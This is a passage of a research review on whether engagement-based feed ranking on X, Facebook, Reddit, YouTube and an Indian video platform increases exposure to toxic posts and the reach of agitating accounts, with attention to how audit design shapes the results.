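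A post can clash with a reader's values without being toxic, as a polite post praising tradition might, and an insult can express values the reader holds. The study is therefore more useful as evidence about how a ranker can come to show people things they don't like than as evidence about toxicity.

People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no relationship to people's values, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies were also only 6.8% of the reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded. But Twitter's 2023 weights counted one reply as much as 27 likes, so under those weights replies would have made up between half and two-thirds of all the points, even though they were the reaction least related to what people value.

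However, the evidence on replies is thin. The researchers could label 961 reactions from 149 people. If 6.8% of those reactions were replies, the comparison between the parties uses about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why Democrats fared worse (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X may have more right-wing content overall, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

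Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, overstates the study's results when it says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the study, only Democrats' replies leaned that way, and only slightly.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better evidence for the role of replies when he responded to the study in a post quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He added that X had changed this part of the ranker a month earlier and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data for either claim, but his account of the problem is more credible than his account of the fix because it goes against the company's interest.

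### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Researchers who work with a platform can assign its users to different feeds at random, which rules out many of the problems of an outside audit. During the 2020 US election campaign, a team of academics and Meta employees moved randomly chosen, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues reported the results in 2023, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

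On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw less content that a classifier marked as uncivil, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A larger amount of political content therefore can't explain the greater incivility in the ranked feed, because that feed showed less of it.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment in which Meta reduced the number of posts users saw from sources that shared their politics. Users' exposure to uncivil content also fell. Much of that content had apparently come from their own side, which doesn't fit the idea that the ranker shows people provocative posts from their opponents. Arguments may start differently on Facebook because it is a network of friends, groups and pages.

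The chronological-feed experiment is better known for finding that the feed barely changed people's political attitudes or their feelings about the two parties, though it reduced the time they spent on the platforms.

An experiment on X similarly found that neither a ranked nor a chronological feed changed affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. But users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. The views of users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't change.

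These results don't contradict the audits. Milli and colleagues found that people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents immediately after reading posts from the ranked feed, but a reaction like that may fade within minutes. A feed can also show more toxic posts without making its readers more partisan, so a null result on people's politics doesn't establish whether ranking raises their exposure to toxic posts.

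### When the ranked feed comes out better

*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) found that insults and similar posts that were unpleasant but didn't break Twitter's rules made up a slightly lower share of what people saw in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. The later audits found the opposite. The study used Twitter's own records from November 2021.

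Users with ranked feeds still saw more of these posts in total, because they saw more posts of every kind. Suppose someone would read 100 posts a day in a chronological feed, 4% of them abusive, and 120 in a ranked feed, 3.8% of them abusive. A smaller share of the ranked feed is abusive, but the person would see about 4.6 abusive posts a day there instead of 4. Audits that compare equal numbers of posts from each feed, like the one by Milli and colleagues, leave out this effect. If a ranked feed has a higher share of toxic posts and also leads people to read more posts, these audits underestimate the increase in total exposure.

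Wang and colleagues also reported results favouring the ranked feed in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024). In late 2023, they had 243 X users spend one week with only the ranked feed and another with only the chronological one. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was less ideologically extreme and slightly more reliable.

This can be reconciled with the other audits because news is only part of a feed, and a smaller part under ranking. Among the users who let Gauthier and colleagues record their feeds, posts from news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the ranked one. Entertainment and posts from political activists made up much of the difference. The remaining news may well have been better than average while the rest of the feed became more hostile.

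### What the two feeds are made of

That change in content can raise measured toxicity even if the ranker has no preference for toxic posts. Suppose 1% of posts from news organizations and 5% of all other posts are toxic. These rates are hypothetical, but news organizations rarely post insults. With 27% news, the chronological feed would be 3.9% toxic, the same as the baseline that Morosini and colleagues measured. With 11% news, the ranked feed would be about 4.6% toxic. Toxicity would have risen by roughly 16% only because other posts had replaced news.

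Ranking would still be the cause of the extra insults users see, but the remedy would be different. Ranking news higher would help, while a rule against rewarding angry replies would not. None of the audits separates the two causes, which would require comparing toxicity within each type of account as well as across the whole feed.

The chronological feed also reflects earlier ranking, because people follow accounts that the ranker has shown them. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect after seven weeks by comparing the chronological feeds of users who had been moved to the ranked feed with those of users who had stayed on the chronological one. The first group's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts, an increase of nine percentage points, although the sample was small and the true increase could be anywhere from three to 15 points. An auditor who compared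 these users' ranked and chronological feeds would attribute the extra posts to the users' free choice of whom to follow.

If the same happens with hostile accounts, audits of established users understate the long-term effect of ranking, because the chronological baseline becomes more toxic along with the ranked feed and the difference between them stays small. Ranking could also make the baseline less toxic, if users unfollow hostile accounts that the ranker keeps showing them. The political results of the X experiment show that ranking can have lasting effects of this kind, but they don't establish whether it makes the baseline more or less toxic.

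### How the design of an audit changes its result

In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested audit methods on a ranker they had built themselves, so they knew how it worked. They simulated the feeds of 6,363 real Twitter accounts over 15 days in March 2023, ranking posts by the predicted probability of a like plus that of a retweet. They then audited the simulated feeds in different ways and compared the results. They didn't measure toxicity, but each of their findings applies to measuring it.

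The length of the browsing session affects the measured difference between feeds. The median session among their volunteers was 30 posts. In simulated sessions of realistic lengths, the ranked feed had about 30% less variety of authors than the chronological one. Counting only the first ten posts would have put the difference at 40%. Milli and colleagues looked at the first ten posts and got consistent results with any cutoff from five to ten, but this can't show whether the difference shrinks further down the feed.

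So does the number of accounts a user follows. For accounts following between 10 and 100 others, the typical post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one, a gap of two hours. With a realistic spread of followed accounts, the ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, nearly twice the gap. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, whereas the artificial accounts in one well-known audit from 2020 followed fewer than 60. Such audits probably understate the effect of ranking. (One sentence in the paper says they may overstate it, but the data and the paper's own conclusion support the reverse.)

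Selectivity explains both results, and it also magnified the small bias in the worked example of negative posts. A ranker is more selective when users read fewer posts or follow more accounts, so two accurate audits of the same ranker can measure quite different amplification.

Ranking can appear to increase or reduce exposure depending on how exposure is counted. In the simulation, 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one post from politicians of the far-left party La France insoumise under ranking than in the chronological feed. Yet those politicians' posts appeared 34% more often in far-left users' feeds, because the ranker concentrated them on fewer people. If it treated toxic posts the same way, an audit that counted exposed users could find that ranking reduced exposure to toxicity, while one that counted toxic posts shown could find that ranking increased it by a third. The audits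 by Milli and Morosini and their colleagues measure the average share of posts, so they don't show how many users account for the increase.

Averages across all users can also mislead, because they depend on the mix of users. Over the whole simulated population, the ranker showed posts by far-right members of parliament 70% more often than the chronological feed did. When the researchers divided the users by political leaning, they found that the ranker mostly favoured politicians close to each user's own views, rather than the far right in general. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more posts from Communist members and 31% fewer from Emmanuel Macron's party.

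The same problem affects the toxicity figures from X. If ranking raises toxicity by 80% for left-leaning users and not at all for right-leaning ones, the overall figure depends mostly on the mix of users an auditor picks. But the audits disagree about the difference between the groups. Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the ranked feeds of both, though they studied real users in 2023 and used a broader measure. The disagreement could come from a change in X's ranker between the two audits, the difference between hostility and toxicity, or the way GPT-4o simulates conservative users.

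Artificial users' behavior has already misled researchers elsewhere. In one audit of YouTube, 100,000 automated accounts watched whatever the platform recommended, and the recommendations increasingly matched each account's politics. Real viewers don't follow recommendations so consistently. *Auditing the audits* also reviews studies of people's actual browsing, which found that YouTube's recommender was not the main reason people watched ideologically extreme videos. Many viewers arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. Morosini and colleagues' agents were less mechanical, since they judged every post before acting. But X's ranker was still learning from unusually active users, because the agents' instructions encouraged them to react to at least one post in five, while the volunteers in *Auditing the audits* liked or retweeted about one in 150.

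### Different years, different rankers

The audits also describe different versions of the platform. Bandy and Lazovich's data are from 2021, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Milli and colleagues collected theirs about four months after the purchase, and Morosini and colleagues collected theirs in the weeks around an election in which Musk had backed the winner. The ranker, the people using the site and the subjects they argued about all changed between these dates. No two audits used the same measure before and after a change, so the slight decrease found in 2021 and the increases found later can't show that the ranker became worse.

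These figures also don't describe X today. If the changes to the reply prediction that Bier described had the effect he claims, a new audit should find far fewer provocative posts in the ranked feed than the 2023 and 2024 audits did. Epstein and colleagues' method would suit a new audit best because it compares posts from the same followed accounts, but the auditors would need to score the posts for toxicity as well as for values.

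## Do toxic accounts gain influence under engagement ranking?

In early 2023, accounts that stirred up conflict tended to reach more people through Twitter's ranked feed than through its chronological one, while many news organizations reached fewer. This is the best evidence that ranking changes who has an audience, but accounts that stir up conflict are not always toxic. Elon Musk's account alone explains nearly all of the measured rise in the concentration of influence.

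Audits of posts can't show whether toxic accounts gain influence. If ranking adds one or two toxic posts to every hundred, the extra posts might come from thousands of people who each lost their temper once and gained no lasting audience, or from a few hostile accounts that reach far more people than before. In the simulation of French political Twitter, constantly negative accounts were more than twice as common in the top 1% as in the population. To find out whether something similar happens on a real platform, researchers have to measure each account's audience.

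### Winners and losers in February 2023

Efstratiou and colleagues used the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues had recorded to count how many participants each account reached in each feed. Because most participants leaned left, the researchers matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones who were similar in age, gender, income and other characteristics, and based their main results on these 376 people. The table shows the results for some widely seen accounts.

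| Account | Participants reached, chronological feed | Participants reached, ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |
| President of the United States (Joe Biden) | 74 | 68 |
| Jack Posobiec, right-wing activist | 31 | 63 |
| Hodgetwins, conservative comedians | 11 | 50 |
| The New York Times | 56 | 23 |
| CNN | 46 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 |
| The Onion, satirical newspaper | 46 | 3 |

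These counts exaggerate the losses. The dataset contains fewer ranked posts than chronological ones, and about 45% fewer pairings of a participant with an account, so an account that the ranker treated neutrally would usually have lost reach too. The smaller sample may account for most of CNN's 50% fall, but the Associated Press lost 77% of its reach and The Onion lost 93%. The counts also understate the gains, because the accounts that gained reached more people in a smaller sample of posts.

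The ten accounts with the largest gains included some nonpolitical ones that mostly post curiosities and video clips, such as fasc1nate and HumansNoContext. Not every account connected with Musk did well, since his rocket company, SpaceX, lost as many participants as CNN.

### How much of the concentration is one account?

Efstratiou and colleagues' centralization score is 0 when all accounts reach the same number of participants and approaches 1 when one account dominates. The ranked feed was more centralized than the chronological feed, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.24.

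Because so many accounts in the sample were barely seen, the score is very close to the share of participants that the top account reached. Musk's account reached 25% of participants in the chronological feed and 48% in the ranked one. Without it, the president's account would have been the most widely seen in both feeds, and the same calculation would give about 0.19 for the chronological feed and 0.18 for the ranked one, so the increase would disappear.

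Influence may still have become more concentrated below the top, where changes barely affect this score. The top ten accounts other than Musk's made up 1.3% of all pairings of participants and accounts in the chronological feed and 2.4% in the ranked one. This comparison is rough because the sample of ranked posts is smaller, but it suggests that Musk wasn't the only one to benefit. Six of the chronological top ten were news organizations, including the BBC and Fox News. The ranked top ten included no newspapers, news agencies or news channels, and political commentators from both sides had taken many of their places.

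### What did the winning accounts have in common?

Efstratiou and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each characteristic of an account, when the others stay the same, relates to the change in the number of participants the account reached between the two feeds. The regression covered the 2,667 accounts that at least three of the 376 participants followed.

Accounts with a larger share of agitating posts gained reach. Accounts that posted more about politics lost reach, as did left-leaning accounts, those with official business or government labels, and those that often posted links. Paying for verification made no clear difference. Right-leaning accounts had gained more than others overall, but this advantage disappeared once the regression controlled for the other factors. On average, 30% of right-leaning accounts' posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts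 and 12% for unaligned ones.

Agitating posts need not be toxic, so the result doesn't apply directly to toxic accounts. Agitation and politics were also correlated (0.61), which makes it harder to interpret a regression where one has a positive coefficient and the other a negative one. In a follow-up analysis, the accounts that did best were right-leaning and had agitating but mostly non-political posts.

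The measure of agitation may also be circular, because the researchers judged each account only by its posts in the participants' feeds, including the ranked feeds. Suppose an account writes ten posts and the ranker shows people only the two agitating ones. The account gains reach and looks entirely agitating, although most of its posts are calm. The result would then show which posts the ranker promotes, but not that habitual agitators gain more influence than occasional ones.

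Efstratiou and colleagues call their study a description of what users saw and make no firm claim about causes. The regression explains about a quarter of the variation in gains. It does not control for other qualities that agitating accounts might have, such as being funnier, faster with news or better at attracting devoted fans.

The strongest predictor of gains was attention from Musk. He had replied to or retweeted 217 of the 2,667 accounts since buying Twitter, and these reached an average of 1.5 more participants in the ranked feed than comparable accounts, or four more per thousand users. Most of the 2,667 accounts reached very few participants to begin with, so even this small gain is notable.

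Musk's attention and agitating posts overlap as explanations, because the accounts he interacted with were also more agitating than a random sample of the others. He interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics had made no difference. If agitating accounts gain reach partly by attracting Musk's attention, the regression understates the effect of agitation, because it attributes that part of the gain to Musk. But he may have come across many of these accounts in his own ranked feed. In that case, the ranker was already promoting them, and his replies were a result of their success.

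### Did Twitter boost its owner?

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranker amplified Musk more than any other account, by a wide margin, but his reach may have had little to do with engagement. While they were collecting feeds, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had deployed code to artificially raise the reach of his tweets. Musk denied the report.

*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) examined the view counts on Elon Musk's tweets. From 13 to 16 February, they rose far above their level in the first week of the month, and their running average reached four standard deviations above normal. View counts on Joe Biden's tweets, used as the comparison, showed no such rise. Musk's tweets also received more likes and replies, but the number per view did not increase.

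The pattern fits a change that showed Musk's tweets to more people. If users had become keener on him, we would expect a higher rate of reactions as well as more views. The pattern isn't proof, because a one-week baseline is short and a single comparison account can't rule out some event that drew attention to Musk. The code that Twitter published in March contained a label for tweets written by Musk, though Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used it for testing and monitoring.

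The suspicious days fall within the 17 days on which Milli and colleagues collected feeds. If Twitter did boost Musk by hand, the rise in the centralization score mostly reflects the owner's intervention, and changing the training signals would not have prevented it. A manual boost is less likely to explain the finding about agitating posts. The researchers capped extreme gains, so Musk's own account can't have driven the regression. They also ignored posts that appeared only because somebody had replied to them, so a boost to Musk's replies wouldn't automatically have increased the reach of the accounts he answered.

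### Why gains in influence last

Gauthier and colleagues found a similar shift in attention in their experiment on X in the summer of 2023, months after the suspected boost. They report that political activists wrote 21.5% of the posts in the recorded chronological feeds and 27.3% of those in the ranked feeds, while the share from news organizations fell by more than half. Liberal and conservative activists both gained share. The article doesn't measure toxicity, so these results don't show whether toxic accounts gained influence.

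The experiment also tracked changes in whom people followed, which the study of paired feeds could not do. Among 556 users who started on the chronological feed, those whom the researchers moved to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts at the end (11.7%, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed). They were also somewhat more likely to follow political activists (14.4% compared with 12.0%), and conservative activists accounted for the entire difference. These gaps amount to about ten and six people, so their true size is very uncertain. The share of users following news organizations did not change.

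Moving other users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no measurable effect on whom they followed. About 12% of them followed activists, a similar share to users who kept the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that people keep following accounts they found through ranking after it stops. They infer this from two separate groups, because nobody in the experiment switched to the ranked feed and then back. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

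Still, the mechanism is plausible because people who follow an account must make a separate decision to unfollow it. Suppose ranking brings an activist 1,000 new followers in a year, and the platform then switches everyone to a chronological feed. Those followers will keep receiving the activist's posts until they unfollow. If the platform keeps ranking posts, the new followers help the activist even more. Twitter drew about half of its candidate posts from followed accounts, so each new follower gives the activist's next posts another chance to enter a feed and collect reactions, which then count in later rankings.

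A toxic account could keep an audience in the same way if ranking first leads people to follow it. But people who see a hostile account in their feed may mute it, or argue with it without following it.

### How few accounts write the toxic posts?

Studies of Reddit and Twitter suggest that most toxic posts come from many more than a handful of accounts. If a handful did write most of them, a small change in those accounts' reach could noticeably change how toxic a platform feels.

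The best-known figures come from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022), which used Perspective to analyse 18 months of English-language comments. Only 3.1% of accounts had ever posted a comment that scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity, but these accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments on the site. Most of them belonged to busy, mostly civil users, and toxic comments made up a median of 2.9% of what they wrote. Someone who posts hundreds of comments has many more chances to post at least one toxic comment than someone who posts three.

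Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the abusive accounts by behaviour. Occasional abusers, who posted a median of 521 comments each, wrote about 70% of the toxic comments. Serial abusers wrote only 3.1%, even though 18% of their comments were toxic, because they posted a median of just 25 comments each.

The 3.1% figure for accounts also depends on the strict threshold. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* and found that the share of accounts with at least one severely toxic comment rises to 13.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and 33.1% at 0.5. The Americans they surveyed guessed about 41%, which is 13 times the share under the strictest definition but only about a quarter higher than the share under the loosest.

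*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) studied 4.4 million users who joined conversations about news outlets and American election candidates. More than half never posted a toxic tweet in these conversations. Most of the toxic tweets came from a large number of slightly or moderately toxic users, and the most active users were toxic less often than the least active ones. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) likewise found that toxic tweets were not confined to a small fringe.

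False news has far fewer sources. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched accounts to American voter records and found that 2,107 of 664,391 people (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news during the 2020 election. These 2,107 people reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that ten accounts posted 62% of the links to low-credibility sites, although such links appeared in only 0.08% of posts.

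The difference may exist partly because a person can keep sharing links without anyone else's involvement, while insults often arise from a particular argument. In the Reddit data, about 96% of toxic exchanges between two accounts were never repeated. Findings about "superspreaders" of misinformation therefore don't carry over to toxicity, even though superspreaders and toxic accounts overlap. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) found in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* that the most prolific spreaders included pundits with large followings and used more toxic language than the typical user who shared misinformation.

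### Are the most toxic accounts popular?

The most consistently toxic accounts on Twitter had fewer followers than the rest, according to *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (Qayyum, Ikram and colleagues, 2023). The study collected 293 million tweets posted between 2007 and 2021, ranked about 138,000 accounts by the toxicity of their median tweet, and compared the top 1% with the others. A bot-detection tool classified just under half of the top 1% as fake followers, which are accounts that exist to inflate somebody else's follower count. Saveski and colleagues also found that toxic replies were more likely to come from users with fewer followers.

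These accounts had evidently not become popular after several years of ranked feeds, but ranking may still have helped them, because they might have had even fewer followers without it. The sample is also unusual because Qayyum and colleagues started with accounts from earlier research on online abuse and could not retrieve the tweets of accounts that Twitter had banned.

These results fit with those of Efstratiou and colleagues if ranking mainly benefits people who provoke abuse rather than people who write it. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, a post scored higher if it was predicted to attract replies. A commentator could therefore post something inflammatory but free of insults, attract hundreds of furious replies and gain a larger audience, while the people who replied with insults gained little. A toxicity classifier would give the commentator a low score and the repliers high ones. No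 study has tested this explanation directly, but if it is correct, a search for toxic accounts with growing influence could miss the accounts that gain most from toxicity.

### Before and after a change of signals

No study seems to have measured the influence of toxic accounts before and after a platform changed its training signals. The closest, *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (Barrie, 2022), compares the months before Musk took over on 27 October 2022 with the weeks after. It tracks 961 accounts with close ties to far-right networks, all of which bought a blue check mark in November 2022. After the takeover, their posts received 70% more retweets and 14% more likes than before, adjusting for how much they posted. Posts by a comparison group of 933 other buyers received 28% more retweets and 4% more likes. The check mark brought no visible further increase.

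Barrie's preferred explanation is that users who sympathized with these accounts joined Twitter or became more active, encouraged by Musk's promises to loosen moderation. He couldn't rule out that the ranker also contributed. The US midterm elections took place less than two weeks after the takeover, and they probably helped political accounts more than the comparison group. Barrie selected the accounts for their place in far-right networks and didn't measure how toxic their posts were.

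A direct test would need toxicity scores for a large set of accounts from before a ranking change, and records of how many people each account reached before and after it. Researchers would then compare toxic accounts with civil ones that started with audiences of similar size. X's cut to the reply weight in August 2026 could serve as such a test if somebody recorded enough feeds before and after it. The records would have to cover many months, because accounts that gained followers under the old weights would keep most of them at first. New accounts would probably show the effect sooner, since they have no followers from the old ranking.

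## How much toxicity would there be without engagement ranking?

Most of the toxicity on social media would probably remain if platforms stopped ranking posts by predicted engagement. Rough estimates from two comparisons, one on X and one on an Indian platform, suggest that users without the usual ranking would still have seen nearly three-quarters as many toxic posts. Neither comparison measures how years of ranking may have changed what people post, so the long-run figure could be quite different.

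Some researchers go further and argue that the ranker contributes little to toxicity. They say people insult each other on any platform that lets strangers talk, and those who enjoy hostile posts will find them without a ranker.

### Insults before ranked feeds

People were insulting each other online long before any platform ranked content by predicted engagement. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms, the earliest from 1989. It counted a comment as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.6. On Usenet, a network of text discussion groups that had no engagement ranking, 5% to 9% of comments were toxic, depending on the topic, compared with 4% to 6% on Facebook and 7% to 8% on Twitter. Voat, an unmoderated site organized like Reddit, had the highest figure,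 19%.

The conversations also followed similar patterns. In every dataset except Usenet's politics group, longer threads contained a larger share of toxic comments. Toxicity stayed roughly level throughout a thread. Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behaviour plays a central role in online hostility, whatever the platform.

Telegram's group chats, which show messages in order of posting, support this view. *From toxicity to conformity* (Alvisi, Popa and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500 million Telegram messages and found that most users match the toxicity of whichever chat they are in. In the same data, 2% of comments on news channels were toxic, compared with 12% on conspiracy channels. Local norms may explain much of this variation.

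But these studies measure how much toxicity people write, while a ranker mainly affects what people see. If 7% of comments are toxic, a ranker could show them to twice as many people without changing the 7%. The comparison is also too coarse to detect an effect as small as the audits found. Morosini and colleagues measured an increase of about 1.5 toxic posts per hundred, while the toxic share of Reddit comments varied from 1% in a science forum to 9% in a news forum.

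Moderation may also hide a difference. Usenet was largely unmoderated, whereas Facebook and Twitter remove some abuse. If ranking led people to write more toxic comments and moderators removed about as many as ranking had added, the totals would look much like these.

In all but one dataset, the share of toxic comments was higher when a conversation was at its busiest than just before. A ranker that rewards replies could increase users' exposure to toxicity, since it would favour busy conversations and so tend to pick the more toxic ones. Rewarding likes might not have this effect, because Avalle and colleagues found that comments above the toxicity threshold didn't gain likes as their toxicity scores rose.

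### Five hundred simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a social network without a sophisticated ranker. Its 500 users were played by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each had a profile based on a real respondent to an American election survey, including age, income, religion and party. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

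The agents sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows going to accounts on the same political side. The top 10% of agents held 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan agents also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation. Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems may come from how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through the reposts, and those accounts gain an audience.

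Each agent saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five from strangers. Among strangers' posts, the software favoured those with many reposts, so half of the feed depended on a popularity measure, although there was no trained model. The paper's description of the platform as having no recommendation algorithm is therefore not quite right. One of the study's six changes put the strangers' posts in chronological order, which is the fairer test of a platform without ranking.

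| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | Partisan agents' advantage appears stronger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Partisan sorting and advantage unchanged |
| Favour posts from the other political side | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Partisan agents' advantage much weaker; same-side follows fall to about 87% |
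| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost somewhat more |
| Hide biographies when agents decide whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

Without the popularity measure, the Gini coefficient of followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, so much of the concentration of influence in this simulation came from the engagement-based half of the feed. Partisan sorting persisted when the feed was chronological, so it did not come from that half.

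The apparently stronger advantage for partisan agents is harder to interpret. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed. But the correlation could rise even if partisan agents gained no extra followers. When accounts gain followers because they are already popular, a few become enormous partly by luck, and their follower counts obscure any small effect of partisanship. With less of this luck, the same small effect produces a higher correlation. Either way, the result agrees with the French simulation, where negative agents also gained influence under a chronological feed.

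The simulation didn't measure toxicity, and strongly partisan users aren't necessarily toxic. Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. An agent told that it is a Republican may act like a stereotypical one, which would exaggerate the sorting. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models have social biases and are hard to validate. They got similar results with two other language models, but all three may share the same stereotypes. The models were probably also trained partly on text that people wrote on ranked platforms, so the agents may reproduce habits that ranking encouraged.

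Some evidence suggests that such agents can predict human reactions in simple cases. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 agents reacting to real posts from X and tested three ways to increase engagement with verified news. The researchers compared the effects of one of these, adding news posts to the feed, with those in a study of human participants. The effects went in the same direction and were of similar size relative to the number of posts added. This is encouraging for short tests of news reading, but it doesn't show that hundreds of agents will form a realistic society over thousands of steps.

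### Italian Twitter in chronological order

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* avoids the problem of stereotyped agents because it uses no language models. It fits a statistical model to real retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, one month at a time, and then simulates a switch to a chronological feed in each of 55 months.

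The switch spread attention more evenly and made the audiences of different political camps overlap more in every month. Larooij and Törnberg's agents stayed just as politically sorted when their feeds were chronological, but that study measured whom agents follow, while this one measured how users divide their retweets among accounts they already retweet. Both findings can be true because people can keep the same one-sided list of accounts and still pay more attention to its less partisan members.

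Only the effect on engagement changed direction from month to month. Retweets rose in about a third of simulation runs whether a tenth of users switched or all of them did, which suggests that something about the month, rather than random variation in the simulation, determined the direction. A platform that tried a chronological feed for a single month could therefore misjudge its effect on engagement.

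The model holds the accounts' posting fixed and doesn't measure toxicity, so it can't show whether a chronological feed would be more civil. But its results vary from month to month, which is a reason for caution about the audits on X, since each covered only a few weeks.

### Removing personalization in India

The most direct test of user demand comes from an Indian video and image platform similar to TikTok. The economist Aarushi Kalra calls the platform "TipTop" to protect its identity. In February 2023, it stopped personalizing the feeds of about two million randomly chosen users and left about six million others as a control group. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* analyses 231,814 of these eight million users, all active on the Hindi version. The study counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored its text above 0.2, a low threshold.

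Over the first month, users in the control group saw an average of 19 toxic posts. Users without personalization saw 27% fewer, or about 14. They also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts of all kinds.

In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the drop in toxic exposure mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic posts using the platform less. The averages suggest a more even split. People viewed 14% fewer posts, which would have reduced the number of toxic posts they saw by 14% if the mix had stayed the same. That is about half of the actual fall, so the rest must have come from a less toxic mix.

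The averages also combine opposite effects on different users. Kalra divided users into five groups by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment. In the top group, toxic views fell by 49%, from 38 a month. In the bottom group, they rose from 10 to about 13. Personalization had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't.

Users' tastes seemed to change very little. People without personalization shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in toxic views, because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra describes this as users seeking out what they like. They did search more, but posts found by searching made up only about 0.01% of the posts viewed, so the change was mostly in how often they shared the toxic posts that still reached them. A survey also found that users who had seen the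 most toxic content before the experiment spent more time on other apps, where they may have found more of it.

Kalra used these results to estimate that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. This estimate comes from a theoretical model that assumes users' preferences are fixed, so it isn't independent evidence that they are.

A more important limitation is that the experiment may not have removed all the effects of ranking. Kalra describes the new feed as a random selection from all posts, but explains in a footnote that the actual procedure was slightly different. The platform's software represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers and matches posts to it. For the treated users, the engineers replaced this list with random numbers close to the average user's, and the software went on matching posts to those. The experiment therefore removed personalization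 but not necessarily the software's tendency to favor posts that appeal to users in general. If toxic posts benefit from that tendency too, the 27% understates the full effect of ranking.

### What YouTube viewers choose for themselves

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked randomly from the sidebar, and the last picked randomly from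 the homepage.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist channels and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

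However, the real people had been using the same recommender, so YouTube may have recommended some of the far-right videos in their histories. The study shows that their choices were more partisan than the recommender's average suggestion, but it doesn't show what they would have watched without recommendations. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019, and it claims that this reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. If so, the later recommendations were moderate partly because of this change, which suggests that the design of a ranker matters a great deal.

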